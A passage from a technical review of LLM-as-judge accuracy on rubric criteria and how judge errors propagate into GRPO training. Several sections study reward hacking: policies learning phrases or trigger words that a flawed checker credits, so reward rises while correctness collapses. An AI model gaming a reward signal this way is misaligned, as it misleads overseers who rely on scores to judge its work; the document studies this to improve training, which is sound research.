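1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) assessed each answer against its whole list of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judged the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. The cases on which they now agreed became the Easy subset, with 2,034 verdicts.
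3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and each gave a verdict. If these two arbiters agreed, the case went into the Hard subset, which has 1,452 verdicts. If they disagreed, the researchers discarded it.

Two people then labelled a random sample of 160 cases and settled their differences by discussion. Their labels matched the models' labels in 85.0% of cases.

The table gives balanced accuracy for a selection of the judges. A dash means that Pan and colleagues reported no score.

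| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in making the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | – | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – | none |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | none |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | first-stage judge |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | first-stage judge |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | none |
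| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | arbiter |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | 79.9 | none |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 83.0 | none |
| o3 | – | 84.8 | arbiter |

Neither subset gives an average error rate, because the first stage removed every criterion on which the four judges immediately agreed. Even Easy therefore leaves out the simplest cases. Hard contains only criteria that still divided the judges after a second, more careful look, so at least one of the four was wrong on every Hard case. This makes the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 look worse than they would on an independent set of difficult criteria.

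o3 has the opposite advantage, because a case entered Hard only if o3 had agreed with its label. This probably doesn't explain most of its lead. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored only 73.6%, while Gemini-3-Pro had no part in the labelling and came within two points of o3.

Wrong labels also limit how high a judge can score. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, a flawless judge would score only around 85%, roughly what o3 and Gemini-3-Pro score, so many of their remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. But if the label errors were random, correcting for them would raise GPT-4o's Hard score only from 56% to about 59%. Many instruction-following benchmarks have relied on GPT-4o as their judge.

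### One criterion at a time, with reasons

Pan and colleagues also varied the judging procedure, using two models on a sample from both subsets. The models judged all criteria in one call or each in a separate call, with or without giving reasons before the verdict.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, no reasons | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All at once, with reasons | 69.9 | 70.4 |
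| One at a time, no reasons | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One at a time, with reasons | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Judging each criterion in a separate call seems to raise scores by 7 to 12 points, but the benchmark's construction favors this method. GPT-4.1 helped label the Easy cases by judging one criterion at a time and giving reasons. Its 95.7% score when it judged those cases the same way again mostly reflects consistency with its earlier judgments. The first stage of construction also kept only criteria that had produced disagreement when all criteria were judged at once.

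The Hard cases are a somewhat fairer test. On these, separate calls added 5 points for Qwen and 4 for GPT-4.1 when both gave reasons. But on criteria about following a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), both models did better when they judged the whole list at once. Giving reasons helped more on the Hard cases than separate calls did, adding 12 points for Qwen and 7 for GPT-4.1 when the calls were separate.

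The method also affects how much judges differ. When three judges scored the same answers all at once without reasons, GPT-4o marked 80% of the criteria as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%. With separate calls and reasons, the three judges' range narrowed to 62–74%. For small models, the way the verdict is extracted also matters. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got better agreement on single criteria from a probe of a 1.7-billion-parameter model than from its written verdicts.

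### Newer judges on clearer criteria

Pan and colleagues' results only cover models up to 2025, and accuracy on disputed cases is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 2,458 verdicts that people had labelled. About two thirds concern long research reports, and the rest concern complete records of coding agents' work. These records average 49,000 tokens, about seven times the length of a report. Two groups labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the disagreements.

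| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

These are again balanced accuracies. The best judge in each column scores about the same as the people, whose scores are probably a little too high because the final labels came partly from their own verdicts. The small Qwen3.5-9B is less than 7 points behind the best judge on reports but almost 18 points behind on coding records, so a small judge that works well on short answers may do badly on long ones.

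Peng and colleagues describe one error involving a coding assistant with two hidden instructions, never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but explained that a rule forbade sharing it. The criterion was whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was good behavior but not what the criterion covered.

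The researchers had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check. People usually don't filter a rubric generator's output this way, so judges are likely to be somewhat less accurate in training.

The measurement closest to real training conditions is in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Two of its authors checked the verdicts of GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used in training, on 100 answers sampled over the course of a run. They agreed with 89.3% of its 664 verdicts and disputed the other 71, or about two for every three answers.

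The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, and the judge agreed with one of them on 87.0% and the other on 89.5%. Most of the judge's errors were false positives. *BLUEX v2* describes slight leniency as preferable in a benchmark that ranks models. Leniency is more worrying in training, because each false positive rewards the policy for something it didn't do.

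Dücker and colleagues' results on the bankers' criteria point to a similar problem with files. Their measure, F1 on unmet criteria, combines the share of real failures that the judge identifies with the share of its "not met" verdicts that are correct. Their judge, Gandalf, which opens the agent's files and can rerun calculations, scored 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the best existing system. If Gandalf did equally well on both parts of the measure, it would still mark as met about one in seven of the criteria that the work failed. The researchers were testing their own product, but the lead is small and they released the bankers' labels for others to check.

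### Agreement with physicians and lawyers

Verdicts that need professional knowledge seem harder for model judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges with physicians on 406 verdicts from HealthBench, and with teaching assistants on 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers. They tested the cheaper models that companies offered for high-volume work as of September 2026, along with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. The figures are simple accuracy.

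| Judge | Physicians | Chemistry graders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6 | 76.1 |
| Jev | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Decider | 75.4 | 80.3 |

Current low-cost judges disagree with the experts on a fifth to a third of criteria. Some of this disagreement must come from the labels rather than the judges. Each medical label was the majority vote of two to five physicians, and each chemistry label came from a teaching assistant. Neither set of labels had the second round of checking that Peng and colleagues used, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't report how often the experts agreed with one another on these two sets.

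In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) used far more expert verdicts: 29,511 from physicians on HealthBench and 17,365 from practicing lawyers on checklists for legal answers. They were testing a judge from their own company, CobuildX, but reported that Jev was more accurate on both sets, by 4.8 points on the medical criteria and 14.1 on the legal ones.

They also compared how each judge and the experts ranked several answers to the same prompt, which matters for GRPO. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On HealthBench, the average correlations were 0.44 for Jev, 0.32 for RubriX and 0.27 for Qwen3-8B. On the legal answers, where the rubrics also included items that count errors, none of the three averaged above 0.07.

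A near-zero correlation is a bad sign for training on legal rubrics with a small judge, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't rank legal answers. The comparison included three lightweight judges and no frontier model. Paramasivam and Rajkumar also don't report how well lawyers agree with each other, so noisy labels could account for part of the result.

Weak judges can also fail at judging prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper mainly from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the same rubrics for comparing expert human writing with text by the model Muse Spark 1.1. On sections of scientific papers, all four gave the experts higher average scores. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, favored the model by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles, while the other three favored the experts on both. The same judge scored 89.8% on research reports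 in Peng and colleagues' test, so a good score on one kind of task is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

The evidence from writing is weaker than the rest because nobody labelled the individual criteria. Li and colleagues assumed that the expert's text deserved the higher score. They had also tuned the rubrics, which are part of their own training method, until a stronger judge favored the human writing. A judge that prefers the model's story might still be applying some of those criteria correctly.

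### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

Asking several judges would catch most errors if their mistakes were unrelated. Pan and colleagues compared the verdicts of four first-stage judges with human labels on 506 cases. The judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed.

Most of this difference would arise even if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose each of the four judges is right 70% of the time. All four are right in $0.7^4$ or 24% of cases and all wrong in $0.3^4$ or 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is correct about 97% of the time. When the judges disagree, the majority is right about 72% of the time if a coin toss settles two-against-two ties. Both results are close to what Pan and colleagues observed, so their figures alone don't show that the judges share errors.

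Their data would also miss the most dangerous shared errors, those that all four judges made from the start. They drew the labelled cases from criteria on which judges had disagreed, then added an edited version of each answer that reversed the correct verdict. The 96.6% is therefore good evidence about agreement on contested criteria but weaker evidence about agreement in general.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges share errors. From each of seven sets of human ratings, mostly on scales of three to five levels, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors. Three language-model judges then rated these 84 cases, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have matched Jev's only 50.3% of the time, according to an estimate based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and correct label. For Decider's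 most confident errors, the observed and predicted rates were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's errors.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible verdicts, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters were on cases where the raters disagreed. But the other judges also repeated Jev's answer more often than would be expected if the judges were independent when all of Jev's errors are counted. This was true on all seven sets, and the excess was 19 to 34 percentage points on six of them. The overlap is smaller on the yes-or-no medical criteria in HealthBench, where the language models repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors, compared with the 24.8% expected under independence.

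Rao and Callison-Burch ran the judges in *Autorubric*, their own software, but report no financial interest in any of the companies whose judges they compared. They can't say why the judges' errors coincide. The judges may all read criteria too literally, lack rating conventions that the human raters knew, or have learned the same habits from similar training data.

Some judges have weaknesses that others don't share. On criteria about putting items in the right order, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, while GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time. A second judge can catch errors like those. Asking the same judge again is less likely to help if it is as consistent as GPT-5 mini, the best of four judges that *Rubricon* compared with experts. Its verdicts agreed over eight runs on 97.2% of criteria, so most of its mistakes probably recur each time. Even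 with different judges, taking the median verdict never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's data.

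## How do these errors reach the model being trained?

An error in the rubric or the verdicts affects GRPO only if it changes how the answers to a prompt compare with one another. Raising every answer's score equally has no effect on training, but raising one answer's score can change the training signal for the whole group. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that depend on something the policy controls, such as tone or a stock phrase, are more dangerous because training makes the answers that trigger them more common.

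### Four errors in one group of answers

The four answers in the earlier example scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a rubric with five equal criteria. The table shows how four errors affect a group like this.

| Error | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages in training | Correct advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer gets one extra credit | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
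| D gets two false credits | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| The rubric omits a criterion of weight 2 that only A fails | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0, +1.41, 0, −1.41 |
| All four answers deserve 0.6, and A gets one false credit | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The extra credit is harmless because the group's mean rises by the same 0.2 as each reward. This holds only if all four answers fail the criterion that the judge wrongly credits. If A and B had met it, only C and D would gain from the error, and the criterion would no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

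When the judge gives D two false credits, B and C also get the wrong training signal, even though the judge graded A, B and C correctly on every criterion. The false credits raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.6. B, the second-best answer, now has an average score, so training stops encouraging it. C now has the lowest score, and training pushes it down about three times as hard as it should. Training neither encourages nor discourages D, which is actually the worst answer.

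In the third case, the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the missing criterion forbids inventing a drug interaction, and A invents one. With that criterion included, the answers would earn 4, 5, 4 and 3 points out of 7. A's score would be average, and training would favor B. Without the criterion, training favors A most, despite the invented interaction.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measures this kind of damage as the cosine similarity between the correct advantages and the ones used in training, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity is 0.63 for both D's false credits and the missing criterion, so the two errors do equal damage to this group. But the judge may not repeat its mistake in the next group, while a fixed rubric will omit the same criterion every time the prompt comes up.

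In the last case, the group should not change the policy, but one wrong verdict produces a full-sized update even if the criterion has little weight. When one of $G$ otherwise tied answers is wrongly given credit, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which grows with group size and reaches 3.87 in a group of 16.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a 10.7% error rate. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 90% of groups of four answers, each judged on five criteria, would contain at least one wrong verdict.

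*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, describes two variants of GRPO that treat such groups differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so A's false credit in the tied group would give A an advantage of only 0.15, half of what it gets in the original, error-free group. DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal, which doesn't help here because the false credit makes the rewards unequal.

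### Errors that fall at random

Suppose the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$ (the false-positive rate) and wrongly rejects a met one with probability $b$ (the false-negative rate). Write $v$ for the correct verdict, 1 or 0. The average verdict $g$ is then

$$E[g \mid v] = a(1-v) + (1-b)v = a + (1-a-b)\,v$$

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of verdicts. If every criterion has the same error rates and a positive weight, an answer that deserves $R$ receives $a + (1-a-b)R$ on average. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $a$, which leaves the differences between answers multiplied by $1-a-b$. (Criteria with negative weights change the constant but not the multiplier.)

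With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the four answers in the example average 0.76, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.34. The gaps between them shrink by 30%, but the order is still right. If the two error rates add up to 1, the judge is as likely to credit an unmet criterion as a met one, so all four averages are the same. If they add up to more than 1, the order reverses.

This describes the average over many groups. In a single group at these error rates, A scores higher than B about 60% of the time, ties with it 28% of the time and scores lower 12% of the time. Training needs many such comparisons before the correct order dominates, so random errors slow learning.

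Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on programming. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against tests, then flipped some of the results at random to control the error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $1-a-b$ | Solved after training |
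|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model still learned with most of the signal gone, but it barely improved when $a+b$ reached 1, and it nearly lost the ability to solve the problems when $a+b$ was slightly above 1. The length limit may have caused some of this collapse, because the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded it, and failing models may write longer answers.

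False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same value of $1-a-b$, but this may depend on how good the policy already is. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong program is $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. At the start, about 87% of programs were wrong. A 70% false-positive rate therefore rewarded most of the wrong programs, giving a $\sigma$ of 0.44. A 70% false-negative rate withheld rewards from most of the few right programs, giving a $\sigma$ of 0.19 and more than twice the difference in advantage. Once most programs are right, the same formula predicts that false negatives do more damage. This suggests that which error does more damage may vary between a rubric's criteria, depending on how often the policy meets each one.

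The same analysis predicts that random errors delay learning without lowering the final result. At $1-a-b = 0.5$, training would need roughly twice as many steps. The runs in the table were too short to test this. The prediction also leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that with a fixed penalty, errors also make the final policy worse. They weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance earlier.

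These results concern answers that are either right or wrong, where one error flips the whole reward. In a rubric, the formula for the average verdict applies to each criterion separately, so there is no single threshold at which learning reverses. A criterion with $a+b$ above 1 pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the other criteria may outweigh it.

### When the error rates are unequal

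Real judges make more errors on some criteria than on others, and this changes how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score the judge gives answers that meet it, minus the average it gives answers that don't. When the judge only marks a criterion as met or not met, the gain is $1-a-b$. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain.

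Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 3 for clear formatting. The judge makes errors 30% of the time in each direction on the dose and 5% of the time in each direction on formatting. The effective weights are $5 \times 0.4 = 2.0$ and $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$, so on average a well-formatted answer with the wrong dose scores higher than a badly formatted one with the right dose. Training therefore favors the wrong answer, even though the rubric gives more points for the dose and the judge is better than chance on both criteria.

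Fan and colleagues found that gain varied widely when the small model Mistral-7B was the judge. On one dataset, its yes-or-no verdicts had an average gain of 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37, although some of that spread probably comes from estimating each gain on a small group of answers.

Rescaling the criteria so that their gains are equal doesn't reliably improve how the scores rank answers. The researchers used the correct labels to rescale the criteria, then counted how often the scores put a whole group of answers in the right order. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share fell from 31.4% to 30.7% on one dataset and rose from 2.3% to 3.0% on the other. For scores based on the judge's confidence, it fell on both, from 75.3% to 70.3% and from 14.9% to 12.4%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its random errors, so knowing exactly how unreliable a criterion is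 doesn't make its verdicts more useful.

Error rates can also differ between answers, which can reverse their ranking even when the judge is better than chance on each. Suppose a careful answer should score 0.6, and the judge makes errors on it 10% of the time in each direction, giving it an average score of 0.58. Another answer should score 0.4 but sounds so confident that the judge credits half of its unmet criteria, while still missing 10% of the criteria it meets. That answer averages 0.66. The reassuring result for random errors therefore requires equal error rates across all the answers in a group, and a judge that favors long or confident answers doesn't meet that condition.

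### Why more criteria don't always reduce the error

A longer rubric gives random errors more chances to cancel out. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to score separate criteria instead of asking for one overall rating, but notes that this reasoning doesn't apply to systematic or correlated errors.

The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the error on one criterion, $M$ the number of equally weighted criteria, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors on any two criteria for the same answer. The standard deviation of the error in the total score is

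$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

A verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong has a $\tau$ of 0.3. With ten criteria and independent errors, the total is off by about 0.095. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 0.22, more than the 0.2 points that separated neighboring answers in the example. Going from ten criteria to a hundred would reduce the total's error to 0.03 if the errors were independent, but only to 0.21 at that correlation.

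Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. Bhattarai and colleagues calculate the effective number of criteria as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The acidosis rubric has seven criteria, but by this measure their errors average out as if there were about six.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that GRPO pushes an answer in the right direction, assuming that the errors in different answers' total scores are normally distributed and independent of one another. Suppose the deserved scores in a group of 16 answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one answer deserves a score 0.2 above the group's mean. By this formula, training mistakenly pushes that answer down about 1.5% of the time with the independent criterion errors above, and about 18% of the time with the correlated ones.

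Errors are correlated in this way when one impression affects several verdicts, for instance when a judge likes an answer's tone and becomes generous on every criterion. Errors shared across the answers to a prompt are usually less harmful, because they tend to shift every score or cancel a criterion's effect without favoring a particular answer. Gupta and Joshi report two measured correlations, but neither is between criteria, so the 0.5 in the calculation above is an illustration, not an estimate for rubric judges. When a rule-based mathematics checker graded eight answers to the same problem, its errors had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that may reflect the problem's difficulty. In another study, the votes of nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

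### Why training seeks errors out

Suppose the judge accepts the sentence "I have weighed the risks of treatment" as an explanation of the dangers of overcorrection in the acidosis case. At first, perhaps one answer in 16 contains it. That answer gets undeserved points and a higher advantage, so training makes the sentence more likely. More answers in the next group contain it, and they get the same undeserved points. Random false credit doesn't build up this way, because it goes to a different kind of answer each time and its effects on the model mostly cancel.

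Once every answer contains the sentence, they all get the same extra credit, as in the first row of the table of four errors. The advantages no longer reinforce the sentence, but they don't discourage it either, so the model keeps writing it and the average reward stays high.

Gupta and Joshi's survey mainly distinguishes errors that a policy can exploit in this way from errors that it can't. They conclude that this difference affects the result of training more than the error rate does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies they review, planted errors in the checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the trained model solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model solved only 0.6%. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving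 at 64.3%. A trigger that the checker accepted only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem. Across triggers, the damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much advantage it brought.

Random errors are far less harmful, even at high rates. Another study in the survey, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. At that rate $1-a-b$ is 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

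Ordinary judges can also do worse than the formula suggests. In *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean that $1-a-b$ was about 0.6, so the policy should still have been able to improve if the errors were purely random. These judges compared answers with a known solution, so the thresholds may differ for rubrics.

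Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. They also note that there is a theory of random errors but not yet one of errors that a policy can exploit. The closest parallel they found for rubrics is an experiment in which reversing the criteria reduced a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out reduced it only gradually. They compare the reversed rubrics to a negative value of $1-a-b$ and the incomplete ones to a small positive value. The second comparison is less convincing, because a missing criterion can consistently push training in the wrong direction, as the invented drug interaction did.

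Rubrics limit the reward a policy can get from one trick. A sentence that fools the judge on one criterion gets only that criterion's weight, so the policy still gains by meeting the others, whereas a word that fools a right-or-wrong checker gets the full reward, and the policy can stop solving the problem altogether. This protection weakens as the policy improves. When all the answers in a group meet the other criteria, the trick may be the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

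### When reward rises and correctness falls

An exploitable error doesn't always make the policy worse, because real improvements can outweigh it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the exact condition for training with an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates at which $p$ and $q$ change during training, the reward rises while correctness falls when

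$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The reward can rise while fewer of the model's answers are both accepted and right. This happens when the wrong share of accepted answers grows enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. Suppose the checker goes from accepting 50% of answers to accepting 60%, while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has improved by 10 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 40% to 36%.

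Equivalently, accepted wrong answers become common faster than accepted answers as a whole. Moya and colleagues proved the condition for right-or-wrong answers, but in this form it also applies to rubrics. The average rubric score is the sum of deserved and undeserved credit, so the deserved part falls whenever the undeserved part grows faster than the total. This holds whether the undeserved credit comes from a wrong verdict or a bad criterion. If the judge also withholds deserved credit, the calculation needs another term, because a policy can raise its score just by learning to present good work in a way the judge recognizes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how undeserved credit grows in rubric training, as the next section describes.

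Training often shifts the balance between right answers and accepted wrong ones, even though the checker gives both the same reward. In a simplified model with one answer of each kind, Moya and colleagues show that the more common answer increases relative to the other, because the policy produces it more often and so reinforces it more often. The starting mix can therefore determine the outcome. In simulations where 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

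They also produced the effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing every digit in a sequence. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. The researchers first trained the model on examples that were 30% right, 30% copied from the hint and 40% rejected by the checker. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

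The task and examples were designed to make copying easy, so this result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show how far reward and correctness can diverge when the checker never changes. Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't in general be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. In their experiment, adding a correction based on the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted answers brought correctness to 95.2%.

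### Why the highest-scoring answers matter most

Scoring errors influence training unequally because training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, mainly from Scale AI) works out the consequences for a policy that has fully adapted to its reward. Such a policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

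To simplify the mathematics, they put both true quality and the proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1 on which the original model's answers are spread evenly. The proxy may put the answers in the wrong order, but it must keep this even spread. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers with proxy reward $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

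With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers by proxy reward make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half make up less than 1%. The following table uses the formula to compare different errors.

| Error in the proxy | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| The order of the worst half is reversed | 0.90 |
| The order of the best half is reversed | 0.60 |
| The order of the best tenth is reversed | 0.89 |
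| The best tenth and the worst tenth swap places | 0.33 |

Errors among the worst half of answers have almost no effect because the trained policy rarely writes those answers. Errors among the best half are damaging when they lift inferior answers to the top of the proxy's ranking, as exploitable errors do, and the worse those answers are, the greater the damage. Confusing excellent answers with one another does little damage because they are all good.

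Unlike the results for checkers, this argument allows for degrees of quality, as rubrics do, but its other assumptions fit rubrics less well. It assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which rules out a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers. It also assumes there are no ties, whereas a rubric with five equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria can give only six different scores. Ties are a particular problem among strong answers, because all those that fully satisfy the rubric get the same score.

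Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a method that adds criteria to separate strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then reads two good answers from other models and adds or changes criteria to reflect how they differ. In the repeated version, the two answers in a pool that score highest on the current rubric become the next pair. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for stating that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

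They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from several versions of this method, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows the results for medicine. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 judged the trained policy's answer better than that of the stronger Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer, first for pairs of strong answers and then for pairs of weak ones. These pairs came from training prompts, and ties counted as errors.

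| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

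The second and third rows support the theory most clearly. Rubrics refined with the stronger model's answers agreed with GPT-4.1 more often on strong pairs and less often on weak ones, and training with them produced a better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because using several models produced the best policy even though agreement was slightly lower on strong pairs and slightly higher on weak ones. Agreement on strong pairs therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement.

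GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect its own preferences. The researchers chose this arrangement to remove any mismatch between the standard in the rubrics and the standard in the test. HealthBench scores, a more independent check because they rely on physicians' criteria, also improved. In finance, the win rate also rose, from 37.2% to 49.6%, as did the score on a benchmark of expert-written rubrics, from 0.269 to 0.302.

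In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics or on those refined with a single pair peaked early, then declined quickly in win rate and benchmark score. Refining the rubrics with several diverse pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, so many errors remained among the answers where, according to the paper, errors matter most.

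## What happens when a model is trained against a weak or biased judge?

A model trained against a weak judge usually improves at first. Later, the judge's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get slightly worse. In the most detailed experiment so far, a medical model trained with a weak judge performed nearly as well as one trained with a strong judge for about 200 steps, then lost around a fifth of its gains. A judge with one large, consistent bias can do more harm. When researchers planted such biases in judges, several models finished training worse than they started.

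### Four runs with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the experiment with the cheap and the strong judge in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used the cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

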